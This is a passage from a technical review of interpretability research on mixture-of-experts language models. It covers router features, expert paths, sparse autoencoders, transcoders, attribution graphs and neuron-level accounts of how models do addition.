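This account fits Lasy and colleagues' finding that an expert's 20 best features fall into about 11 clusters of meaning, compared with 16.6 for random features. The 16.6 figure assumes clusters of equal size. With unequal clusters, random features would fall into fewer, and the experts would look even less coherent by comparison. But Lasy and colleagues let each feature count for only one expert. If several experts share a theme, this rule divides the theme's features among them and could make each expert look more mixed than it is.

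They then tested whether the features help describe experts in words. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a description of each expert from examples of its 45 best features. GPT-5.6 Luna received the description and 100 passages with certain tokens highlighted, and had to pick the 15 whose highlighted tokens the router had sent to that expert. The table gives the F1 scores for this method, called RouterInterp, and for two alternatives.

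| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the tokens most often routed to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Description from the passages where the expert adds most | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Description from features (RouterInterp) | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Answering "yes" every time | 0.26 | 0.26 |

RouterInterp has a clear lead, but its descriptions are far from complete. In one gpt-oss-20b setting, precision was 0.47 and recall 0.64, so more than half of the passages the scorer picked were wrong. Turning features into words causes some of the error. On the related task of predicting selection at single tokens, a classifier that used the features directly scored 0.73 on one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 0.74 on one layer of OLMoE. The autoencoders also analyse the vector before the layer's attention step, so they miss whatever that step adds to the router's input.

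Longer descriptions score better, but going from 25 features to 45 adds only about 0.03. A long list of triggers can predict when an expert runs without explaining why those triggers belong together. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether the router groups tokens that are similar or tokens that need similar processing. Answering that would require looking at what the expert does with the tokens.

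### Expert paths

Tokens sent to the same expert in one layer may go to different experts in the next. For example, a word for a bruise and a word for a diode could both go to Expert 2 in layer 12 and then to different experts in layer 13. Ye and colleagues therefore propose interpreting a token's expert path, the sequence of experts it passes through across layers. They use only the router's top choice in each layer.

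One study followed about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b and grouped those with identical paths. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", a Chinese term for blood fats and the Spanish word for fat. In Qwen3, the colon took visibly different paths in Python type annotations (which state what kind of value a variable holds), before lists, and between hours and minutes.

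Paths will look more coherent than experts because each path is a much narrower category. Two tokens share a path only if they have the same top expert in every layer, and with 32 experts in each of nine layers there are about 35 trillion possible paths. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that tokens concentrate on a small fraction of these paths even in a model with ordinary, independent routers. But even a common path covers far fewer tokens than an expert does.

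A control by Ye and colleagues shows how much the narrowness of a group matters. In each layer, they sorted tokens into 32 clusters using the visible part of the vector, the blind part or the whole vector, then grouped tokens that shared the same cluster in all nine layers. About 95 per cent or more of the groups were interpretable in all three cases, so interpretability alone is no reason to prefer paths.

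Ten examples from a group contained an average of 4.3 distinct tokens when the clustering used the visible part, compared with 1.1 for the blind part and 1.4 for the whole vector. Groups from the visible part contained different words with related uses, while the others mostly repeated a single word. This result is the better evidence for paths because it suggests that routing in the middle layers depends on something more abstract than the token itself.

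### Forcing tokens onto a path

Tokens on the same path may have similar meanings only because they started with similar vectors. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) forced tokens onto chosen paths in Qwen3-30B-A3B to test whether the path itself affects what a model writes. For each layer, they recorded the top expert for a few example tokens and took the most common one as the target. While the model generated text, they added a fixed amount to the target's score, usually 8 points in layers 16 to 31. The router chose the other seven experts as usual.

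The clearest result was a change in output format. After a colon in a Python type annotation, the model normally writes a type such as "int". When Athmaram and colleagues forced that colon onto the path that colons take in clock times, the share of digits in the output rose from 0.087 to 0.792. A random path with the same boost gave 0.018. The outputs were mostly strings such as "188108824081", not times of day, so the path seems to promote digits more than the idea of time.

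Topics had much less effect on the text. Athmaram and colleagues built a religion path from Chinese words and applied it to 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". English religion words became 7.1 times as probable as with a random path, so the effect does not depend on repeating the example words. But their total probability rose only from 0.12 to 0.83 per cent. A money path raised the probability of money words by a factor of 3.6, but their share of the generated words stayed near 1 per cent. Of the nine topics, religion and money responded strongly, law responded weakly, and the other six did not respond reliably.

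Athmaram and colleagues suggest that digits spread because each one makes the next more likely. When they forced only the first four generated tokens onto the clock-time path, the share of digits still reached 0.60. They suppose that topic words don't reinforce themselves this way, but did not test it. A simpler explanation is that words with a combined probability below 1 per cent seldom appear, so they have little chance to influence what follows.

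Forcing the path also changed the experts' weights. An expert that is naturally the top choice has a routing weight of about 0.42, but the boost raised the target's weight to about 0.96. This left 0.04 for the other seven experts combined, nearly switching them off. Athmaram and colleagues therefore repeated the religion experiment with smaller weights. At a nominal weight of 0.42, religion words were still 3.45 times as probable as in the unmodified model, although the result on a second list of words was not statistically significant. At an equal share of 0.125, the effect disappeared. Random experts did not reproduce the effect at any weight, so the choice of expert matters as well as its weight.

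In OLMoE, the original boost did not increase the share of digits. When Athmaram and colleagues kept the total routing weight at its natural level, the share rose from 0.04 to 0.28, but only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. The religion path did not make religion words more frequent than in the unmodified model.

These experiments show that a path can change the output, just as restoration shows that a single component can, but not that the model needs the path in normal use. When Athmaram and colleagues removed one naturally selected expert from a path, the probability of the right answers did not reliably fall more than when they removed a comparable expert. For clock times, the model was already 99.98 per cent certain, and other experts may also have compensated. Removing every expert on a path would be a stronger test, which they leave to future work.

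### Expert, feature or path

Researchers disagree about which unit they should interpret, and each side can point to results that the others have to explain.

| Unit | Best evidence | Tokens that the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Most labels by Herbst and colleagues score above 0.8 and predict routing on new sentences | Those where the expert adds the longest vectors |
| Feature | Lasy and colleagues predict selection better from features than from whole-expert labels | A sample of all tokens that the router sends to the expert |
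| Path | Ye and colleagues find related words from several languages on one path, and Athmaram and colleagues change the output's format by forcing a path | Those with the same top expert in every layer of a range |

These results measure different things. Suppose the router selects an expert for injuries and for diodes, but the expert adds a long vector only for injuries. A label based on its longest vectors would include only injuries, while a list of its routing features would include both topics, and both descriptions would be correct. The tests also differ in difficulty. Half of the passages in Herbst and colleagues' test are positive, so answering "yes" every time scores 0.67 there, compared with 0.26 in RouterInterp's. The low scores that Lasy and colleagues found for whole-expert labels therefore don't refute the high ones, but they show that such labels cover only part of what an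 expert handles.

Image models show the same gap between what an expert is selected for and what it responds to. In *Beyond Routing* (2026), routing counts suggested that experts specialised in categories such as birds or trucks, but the images that activated them most strongly suggested that they responded to shape, colour or texture.

Zhou and colleagues propose a fourth unit, sets of neurons spread across several experts. In six models, they selected the 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer that contributed most on text from a given domain. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 per cent. Random sets would share about 6 per cent.

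They use this to reconcile the earlier findings. Each expert serves several domains, but it holds more than its share of the neurons for some of them, and the router tends to send it more text from those domains. This link is partly built into the measure, because a neuron's score includes its expert's routing weight and grows with how often the expert runs. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often each expert ran, the typical correlation between an expert's neurons and its routing fell from 0.37–0.67 to a modest 0.16–0.38.

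Features are the best-supported unit for explaining why the router chose an expert. The router's scores depend on directions in the vector, and a path records choices that those directions have already determined. None of these results shows which unit best describes what the expert does once selected. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists the correct unit as an open question and calls for tests based on intervention.

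One such test would start with several thousand tokens that use the same expert. A researcher would remove the expert at each token, keep later routing fixed, and record how every logit changes. They would then group the tokens by the feature that did most to select the expert, and separately by the path the tokens had taken up to that layer. For each grouping, they would calculate the average change in each group from half of the tokens and use it to predict the changes in the other half. Finer groups could predict better just because they are smaller, so both groupings would need the same number of groups, with random groups of the same sizes as a baseline.

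If the expert is the right unit, a single average over all its tokens should predict the changes about as well as grouping the tokens by feature or by path. If either grouping predicts the changes better, the expert does different things for different features or paths. Repeating the test in early, middle and late layers would show whether the answer depends on depth.

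## Looking inside an expert: how its output is computed

Whether researchers describe experts, features or paths, an expert's output comes from its neurons. The formula given earlier for super experts holds for every expert in Mixtral, OLMoE and Qwen3:

$$E(x) = W_{down}\bigl(\mathrm{Swish}(W_{gate}\,x) \odot W_{up}\,x\bigr)$$

The function $\mathrm{Swish}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $z$ is large and negative. Lo and colleagues define a neuron as one row of $W_{gate}$, the same row of $W_{up}$ and the matching column of $W_{down}$. If we call these $a_j$, $b_j$ and $d_j$, the output is a sum over neurons:

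$$E(x) = \sum_j \mathrm{Swish}(a_j \cdot x)\,(b_j \cdot x)\,d_j$$

The number that multiplies $d_j$ is the neuron's activation. Each neuron has two input directions and one output direction. For a Mixtral expert, the sum has 14,336 terms, which together use about 176 million weights.

### A two-neuron expert

Suppose again that the residual stream has only two numbers. Neuron 1 has the gate row (1, 1), the up row (1, −1) and the output direction (0, 1). Neuron 2 has the gate row (−1, 0), the up row (0, 1) and the output direction (1, 0). The table shows what both neurons compute for two tokens.

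| Token's vector | Neuron | Gate sum | After Swish | Up sum | Activation | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 3 | 2.86 | 1 | 2.86 | (0, 2.86) |
| (2, 1) | 2 | −2 | −0.24 | 1 | −0.24 | (−0.24, 0) |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 3 | 2.86 | −1 | −2.86 | (0, −2.86) |
| (1, 2) | 2 | −1 | −0.27 | 2 | −0.54 | (−0.54, 0) |

The expert outputs (−0.24, 2.86) for the first token and (−0.54, −2.86) for the second. Neuron 1 produces nearly all of this output, and its contribution has opposite signs for the two tokens. Because Swish hardly changes a gate sum of 3, the neuron's activation is roughly $(x_1 + x_2)(x_1 - x_2) = x_1^2 - x_2^2$. When both inputs are positive, the sign of the activation depends on which input is larger.

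The same algebra works for any neuron with a large positive gate sum:

$$(a \cdot x)(b \cdot x) = \tfrac{1}{4}\Bigl[\bigl((a+b)\cdot x\bigr)^2 - \bigl((a-b)\cdot x\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

A strongly positive activation means $x$ lies mostly along $a+b$, and a strongly negative one means it lies mostly along $a-b$. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore counts every neuron as two features, one for each sign.

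We now know exactly what neuron 1 computes but not what it is for, because the formula doesn't show what the two numbers represent. If they measured how much the text looks like Spanish and how much it looks like Portuguese, the neuron would be distinguishing the two languages. In Mixtral, the vector has 4,096 unlabeled numbers.

A neuron may also have several unrelated uses, although Herbst and colleagues found this less of a problem in experts than in dense models. How coherent a neuron looks depends on which activations a researcher examines. In the dense model Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's highest activations were about as coherent as those of learned features, but its full range of activations was noticeably more mixed.

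Even when a neuron has one clear meaning, the formula for its expert's output doesn't show how the neuron affects the rest of the model. The vector it adds might raise the logit of a word, change which expert a later router selects, or be cancelled by an equal and opposite vector two layers later.

### Sparse autoencoders: naming the directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to break a vector into parts that a person can name. Its encoder multiplies the vector by a large matrix to score each of many thousands of features, and keeps only the few highest. Its decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up those features' directions. After training, people or language models read the passages where each feature is active and write a label for it. Lasy and colleagues used such features to explain why a router selects an expert, and the same tool can describe what experts output.

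Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained autoencoders with about a million features each on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Since a layer's output is a weighted sum over experts, an active feature's score splits exactly into one term for each expert:

$$f = \sum_i g_i\,\bigl(w \cdot E_i(x)\bigr) + b$$

where $w$ is the feature's row in the encoder and $b$ is a constant. In layer 30, the largest of the eight terms averaged 51 per cent of the positive total, while the largest routing weight averaged only 23 per cent. Sorting exaggerates this contrast, because even experts with no preferences would differ by chance on each token, and the largest term would then be well above average.

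The results for individual experts are stronger evidence. Over 1.5 billion tokens, between 57 and 62 per cent of the features in each layer had exactly one expert with a share of at least 20 per cent. Eight experts that always ran together and contributed equally would have 12.5 per cent each, so running often is not enough to pass this threshold. Different experts also dominated almost entirely different features. In layer 30, judging by GPT-5.5's descriptions of the features, one expert dominated features for Java and Android code, another those for web pages, and another those for geography and weather.

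This method identifies which expert supplies a feature, but not how the expert computes it. If one expert used a lookup table and another used a rule to compute the same vector, the method would give identical results for both. Zhuo and colleagues also leave out negative contributions, because a feature that an expert suppresses completely never shows up as active. An expert that mainly suppresses features could therefore look inactive. Autoencoders are also unstable. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite earlier work in which two autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values learned mostly different features.

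### Transcoders: replacing the network

A transcoder is trained to predict a feed-forward network's output from its input, using a small number of active features. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) calls it a "functional substitute" for the original network. Each feature has an input direction that activates it and a direction that it adds to the output, so a researcher can follow a computation from one feature to the next.

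The substitute may compute the right output differently from the network it replaces. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked 13 transcoders of dense models for this. In late layers, many of the active features were near copies of single neurons, with almost the same input and output directions. To compare the computations, they measured how small changes in the input change the output of the transcoder and of the real network. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, these responses had a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron copies alone reached the same 0.3, while all the other features together reached only 0.05.

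The other features also depended heavily on the random values from which training started. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting values. Even when each transcoder had a million features, the two shared only about 22,000, slightly more than the 20,480 that the layer's neurons provide if each neuron is counted twice. In one training setup, many of the remaining features had barely changed from their starting values.

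Transcoders can still separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons respond in one layer. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "ted". A transcoder combines such neurons into features whose strongest examples are all the word "red". It remains uncertain whether the model itself uses "red" as a unit in that layer.

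Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders altogether for mixture-of-experts models, because these models have so many neurons. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584, and a typical transcoder for a model that size would have 262,144 features. At best, it would reproduce every neuron twice. The one they trained captured only 26 per cent of the neurons, or 44 per cent when they initialized its features to the neurons' directions. They recommend that a transcoder have at least four times as many features as there are neurons, which would mean about 459,000 for a Mixtral layer.

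### Attribution graphs: following a computation through the model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a way to trace how a model reaches its answer to one prompt. The Anthropic team analysed Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller 18-layer model using cross-layer transcoders. Each feature in these transcoders can add to the output of its own feed-forward layer and every later one.

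For a given prompt, they substitute the features for the feed-forward networks and add a correction wherever the substitute is wrong, so the final output matches exactly. They also hold the attention weights and the rescaling factors at the values they had on that prompt. With these fixed, the effect of one active feature $s$ on the input to a later one $t$ is simply

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

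where $a_s$ is the first feature's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is a fixed weight. They draw these effects as a graph that runs from the prompt to the answer, delete the parts with little influence, and group similar features by hand. Then they change some of the features in the real model to see whether the rest respond as the graph predicts.

The corrections can hide much of the model's computation. Without them, the largest substitute for the 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original on only half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. In the graph for one disguised request for malware, almost every node on the disguised words was a correction, and the graph could not show where the refusal came from.

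Holding attention fixed also leaves the model's attention unexplained. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the answer "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part.

Cross-layer features can also shorten a chain the model really uses. In one comparison, ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven successive features for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer version merged them all into first-layer features. Ameisen and colleagues found that the graph predicted the effects of an intervention reasonably well one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the real effects, but that the errors grew over later layers.

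Removing one feature at a time is a weak check on such a graph. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that removing most cross-layer features individually had no effect. On average, only 185 features had any effect in Gemma 2 2B, and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B. The rest could be irrelevant or backups for one another.

A graph can also use the model's own neurons. *ADAG* (2026) keeps the model's normal forward run, makes only the backward calculation of influence linear, and drops neurons below a threshold. Ameisen and colleagues found that raw neurons did substantially worse than either kind of transcoder. But Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, once the researchers had fitted one extra matrix to the neurons' output. The neurons still reconstructed the output itself less well.

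### Causal abstraction: starting from a hypothesis

With the methods described so far, researchers find parts of the network first and interpret them afterwards. In causal abstraction, a researcher instead begins with a small program that might describe the model, such as "add the two numbers, then convert the total into a month". The researcher then tests whether some part of the network plays the role of each variable.

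Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested such programs on Llama-3.1-8B, a dense model. They ran the model on "two months after April" and "six months after October". If they had found where the model stores the starting month, copying only that information from the second run into the first should make the model answer "December", two months after October.

To find the place, they used distributed alignment search, a training procedure that looks for a few directions in the residual stream where the copying works. If the columns of $R$ are those directions, $h_o$ is the vector in the original run and $h_c$ the one in the other run, the patched vector is

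$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{\top} h_c - R^{\top} h_o)$$

The share of prompts on which the model then gives the program's answer measures how well the program fits.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that a search this flexible can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first tracks the month, but later layers use only the second, which is always 0. The vector is (−1, 0) in the original run and (1, 0) in the other run. Copying either number alone doesn't change the answer. But if the search picks the diagonal direction, the patched vector is (0, 1), and the answer changes because the second number now has a value it never normally has. The researcher would conclude that the diagonal stores the month, although the model never used it that way.

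A successful swap therefore needs supporting evidence that doesn't come from the same search. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons that write to the directions they had found, then removed those neurons.

### Parameter decomposition: splitting the weights

All of these methods, apart from those that use raw neurons, describe activations. Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into a sum of simpler pieces,

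$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_m$$

and trains the pieces so that they add up to the original weights, each is as simple as possible, and only a few are needed on any one input. The result is a list of pieces with the inputs on which the network needs each one. A piece can take in parts of many neurons, so the 19 neurons of the rule-based adding expert from the theory section might come out as one piece.

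Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in 2025. Their first version took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings, and a second paper that year tried to fix both problems. They tested both versions on models they had built to make the answers checkable, which were much smaller than an expert with 176 million weights. Nobody appears to have published such a decomposition for a routed expert in a large language model.

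### How dense models add

Addition is the best example of what these methods can achieve together, though they have achieved this only in dense models or in models whose design is not public. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" and found a graph with parallel paths. On one path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, and that feature supports totals ending in 5. On another, features for the rough sizes of the two numbers support totals near 92, and together the paths single out 95.

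The interventions mostly agree with this account. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the feature for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit didn't change, which fits the idea of separate paths. The 8 would make sense if the model had added 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, reversing the feature for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

They also explain why the model would need features for combinations such as "6 and 9". A feature that adds up evidence from two digits and is active when the total is above a threshold can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the combined evidence for the first two sums equals the combined evidence for the other two.

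This argument is weaker for Llama and Mixtral, because their neurons multiply two such sums. For digits $a$ and $b$, a neuron with gate sum $a+b-4.5$ and up sum $5.5-(a+b)$ would have a positive activation only when the digits add up to 5. Some of the table-like features in a graph may therefore come from the transcoder's design rather than from the network it replaces.

An earlier study, by Nikankin and colleagues, had described addition in a similar way to Ameisen and colleagues, as a "bag of heuristics" that each narrow down the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed a trigonometric account instead. In this account, a model represents a number $n$ as the hand of several clocks at once. On a clock with period $T$ the hand is at the angle $2\pi n/T$, so the clock with period 10 shows the last digit, and the clock with period 2 shows whether the number is odd. Adding two numbers means adding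 their angles, and

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

requires products of the kind that a gated neuron computes.

Feucht and colleagues found neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that fit the clocks closely. Swapping the month, weekday or hour in a question succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time just before the feed-forward network in layer 18. Just after it, swapping the month mostly failed, but swapping the answer worked. Twenty-eight of the layer's 14,336 neurons wrote strongly to the directions that hold the total.

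| Neurons removed from layer 18 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| The 28 addition neurons | 24% |
| All except the 28 | 86% |

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the clock with the same period. For 18 + 4, the vectors from the period-10 group add up to a hand that points to 2. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the neurons respond to one number through the gate row and to the other through the up row, so multiplying the two rows' outputs combines the numbers directly. But in plain addition, all 28 neurons mix the two numbers in both rows.

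The model uses the same neurons for "six months after August". It first computes 14, then converts it to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying the total from such a question into an addition prompt, where the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. When they removed only the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. A contribution score for the whole layer would not have predicted either result.

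The two accounts of addition may describe the same thing at different levels. A clock with period 10 tracks the last digit, as the last-digit path does, and clocks with longer periods track the rough size of the total, as the rough-size path does. But Ameisen and colleagues also found features for totals that begin with particular digits, which clocks do not describe well. The studies used different models and methods, so part of the disagreement could come from differences between Haiku and Llama.

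Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features with neurons in the same Llama layer. In one transcoder, 87 features wrote to the directions for the total, and 63 of them closely matched addition neurons. Removing those 63 lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 75.2 per cent. Removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6 per cent, a far larger drop than the two separate losses combined. This looks like the backup pattern from the theory section and suggests that the 24 features carry something the model can use.

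Even this account is incomplete. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how later layers turn 14 into "February". They also suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods, because without the layer's other neurons, the model failed mainly on sums of large numbers. When they moved the clock hands directly, they had to exaggerate the change tenfold to steer the answer reliably.

### How far the analysis of routed experts has got

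As of December 2026, nobody appears to have traced a routed expert in a large language model from named input features, through its neurons, to its effect on an answer. The closest work is the account of the outlying weights in Qwen3's super experts, which supply something close to a constant.

Shabalin and Piotrowski have begun to study this with graphs of raw neurons. They ran 23 short prompts through Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has one shared expert and 128 routed experts in each layer, and added up the influence of each expert's neurons on the answer. Among the routed experts, the most influential one usually accounted for most of the influence. They also inspected a few graphs from two Qwen models by hand and found that the important neurons in a layer often came from one expert and had a common theme.

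In most layers of the Gemma model, the routed experts together held less than half of the influence, and the shared expert held the rest. This suggests that researchers can't simply study one expert at a time. But Shabalin and Piotrowski can't tell whether routed experts really matter less in those layers or whether the graphs underestimate them. They call the work preliminary, and they did not test their findings by intervening on the experts' neurons.

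*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) shows how such models can store facts as key-value pairs in sparse, task-specific circuits. It does not establish that Mixtral stores facts this way.

Another approach is to change the design so that experts are easier to interpret. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) built a small language model with 768 experts per layer, each with eight neurons. Every expert receives the whole vector but can change only one number of the output, and no two experts in a layer change the same number. They had a language model describe what each output number responds to, then scored how much better each description fitted its own number than other numbers. The new design scored 0.523, a dense model 0.375 and a standard mixture-of-experts model 0.268. The standard model may have scored lowest because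 its experts all write to the same output numbers.

They then traced four of these numbers that lead the model to complete "A right angle is 90" with "degrees". They also changed the model's next word after "A rectangle has four" from "sides" to "degrees" by adding the values that seven numbers had on the first prompt. This connects particular experts to a particular word, but explains little about how the eight neurons inside each expert produce its number. The design also had a higher loss, 2.417 compared with 2.22 for the standard mixture-of-experts model, which used 3 per cent more computation per token.

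### What routing complicates

Most of the methods above assume that small changes have proportionate effects, and a router breaks this assumption. In the toy layer from the background section, a tiny change in the token's vector can replace expert A with expert B, because their scores tie whenever the vector's two numbers are equal. At (1.5, 1.5), either expert would have a routing weight of 0.18, so the swap makes the layer's output jump by 0.18 times the difference between their outputs. A calculation based on the slope at (2, 1) leaves out this jump.

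An attribution graph can hold the selection of experts fixed, as it already does with attention patterns. It then explains how the model produced its answer with those experts, but not why the router selected them. This is reasonable because sub-scores and routing features address the selection. But if an intervention in the real model causes a later router to select different experts, the graph's prediction will be wrong even if the graph describes every expert correctly.

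Routing weights can change an expert's contribution even when the same experts are selected. Mixtral's two routing weights add up to 1, so lowering one expert's score raises the other's weight. If C's score in the toy layer fell from 3 to 2, A's weight would rise from 0.27 to 0.5 and its weighted output would nearly double, although A's neurons computed the same thing as before. A researcher who sees an expert's contribution grow therefore has to check whether the change came from inside the expert or from its routing weight.

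Experts also behave unpredictably on tokens they do not normally receive. Training corrects an expert only on the tokens the router sends it, so its output on other tokens was never trained to be useful. When Lo and colleagues ran all of Mixtral's experts on the same tokens, the outputs of the two selected experts tended to resemble each other more than those of the rest. If a researcher forces an expert to process an unfamiliar kind of sum and it fails, the failure may reveal nothing about how it handles its usual sums. A transcoder for a single expert also has less training data, since the router sends that expert only a fraction of the tokens.

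### A programme for one of Mixtral's arithmetic experts

A researcher could start with the expert in Mixtral's middle layers that scores highest on addition by the method of Dixit and colleagues, and first check that it matters when the model produces the answer. Mixtral's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the model writes the answer to "36+59=" one digit at a time. Once the model has written the 9 and has to produce the 5, the researcher can remove the expert at that token alone, holding later routing fixed. If this does not lower the probability of 5, the expert probably supports arithmetic indirectly, as Expert 3 does, and the researcher should choose another.

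To name the expert's input features, the researcher would record the vectors it receives on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and search them for directions that encode the last digit of each number and whether there is a carry. The researcher would then test each direction by swapping its value between sums. For example, copying the value for the first number's last digit from 37 + 59 into 36 + 59 should change the last digit of the answer from 5 to 6. To guard against the error that Makelov and colleagues described, the researcher would also check that the value along each direction varies in ordinary runs and that the expert's gate and up rows respond to it.

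Removing the expert's neurons one at a time and in groups would show which ones these sums depend on. For each of those neurons, the researcher would plot the gate sum, the up sum and the activation on a grid, with the last digit of one number along each axis. A neuron that responds to one pair of digits, like an entry in a table, would show a single bright cell. One that responds to the digits' total would show diagonal stripes. One whose gate sum depends on one digit and whose up sum depends on the other would show horizontal stripes in one of those two plots and vertical stripes in the other.

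Mixtral's history might make this step easier. When Lo and colleagues reordered the neurons in Mixtral's experts to make the experts match as closely as possible, the order changed little in the layers they checked. A given neuron therefore probably has a counterpart at the same position in the other seven experts, and perhaps in the dense Mistral 7B. A researcher could first find the addition neurons in Mistral 7B, which has no router to complicate the work, and then look for them in Mixtral.

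The **hypothesis** has to be specific enough to be wrong. One possibility is that a named group of neurons represents the last digits on clocks with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and that their combined output indicates the last digit of the total. Another is that each neuron responds to one pair of digits. The first is plausible because Llama uses such clocks, but Llama 3.1 encodes a number such as 36 as a single token, so Mixtral may well work differently.

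Before running any interventions inside the expert, the researcher would write down their predicted effects. If the expert uses a table, removing the neuron for 6 and 9 should damage only the 100 sums whose first number ends in 6 and second in 9, or 200 sums if the same neuron also handles 9 and 6. If it uses clocks, removing the neurons with period 2 should make the model less certain across all the sums. When the correct answer is 95, for example, probability should shift towards 94 and 96. Removing the same number of other neurons with similar activations would show how much damage any such removal causes.

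New inputs, such as three-digit sums, sums in words and questions about months, would show whether the account extends beyond the prompts that produced it. The researcher has to check the routing before interpreting a failure. If the router sends "thirty-six plus fifty-nine" to a different expert, the failure doesn't test the hypothesis about the first expert, and the researcher then has to ask whether the second expert contains counterparts of the same neurons.

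To trace the expert's output downstream, the researcher would replace its output for 36 + 59 with its output for 36 + 58, once with later routing fixed and once with the later routers free to choose again. If the account is right, the model should move towards answering 94. Recording which later neurons, attention heads and routers respond would show how the digit gets from the expert to the logits. As a control, the researcher would change the expert's output by the same distance in a random direction. If that lowered the probability of 5 as much as the swap did without favouring 4, it would show that later layers need the expert's output to be undisturbed, but not that they get the digit from it.

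## Systems whose workings are known: tests of the methods

Nobody knows in advance how a Mixtral expert does addition, so even a careful study of one can't be checked against a known answer. Researchers can instead test their methods on a machine people designed, on networks small enough to search completely, or on models built so that each part is easy to interpret.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

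In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from its 3,510 transistors, through its logic gates and adders, to its cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions. Kording also co-wrote the Mixtral attribution study by Dixit and colleagues.

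They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. (The published counts add up to one more than the total.)

| Games that no longer start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

The removals correctly show which transistors each game needs to start, but reveal almost nothing about how the chip works. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to conclude from these results alone that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors", because the transistors form simple parts such as adders, and no part is specific to a game.

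Shapley values would do no better here. Suppose a game fails whenever any one of its essential transistors is missing, regardless of what else is missing. Adding an essential transistor in the clock circuit then makes no difference if an essential transistor in an adder is still missing, and vice versa. The two therefore make the same difference to every combination of the remaining transistors, so the symmetry axiom gives them equal values. The same holds for any such pair, so all the essential transistors for a game, at least 1,560 of them, would get the same score.

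Observing the chip also produced misleading results. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although those transistors have no direct role in setting it. Another method, which checks whether one region's past activity helps predict another's, correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator (the register that holds results), but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

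Removing parts should reveal more about Mixtral than about the chip, because Mixtral still solves most of its maths problems without 70 of its experts, and Dixit and colleagues tested it on narrower tasks than starting a game. Jonas and Kording also expect removals to be more informative when a researcher can control exactly which computation is running. But even on a narrow task, removal shows only which parts are needed. Mixtral needs Expert 3 for addition much as Donkey Kong needs the chip's clock, and neither result identifies the part that adds.

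### Two ways of adding on a circle

Small networks trained on arithmetic provide a closer comparison. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier found that such a network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles, as the neurons in Llama appear to do. Zhong and colleagues found that some networks do this but others use a different procedure, although both kinds answer every test question correctly.

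The networks that add angles use the "clock" procedure, in which the score for a possible answer $c$ is

$$\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

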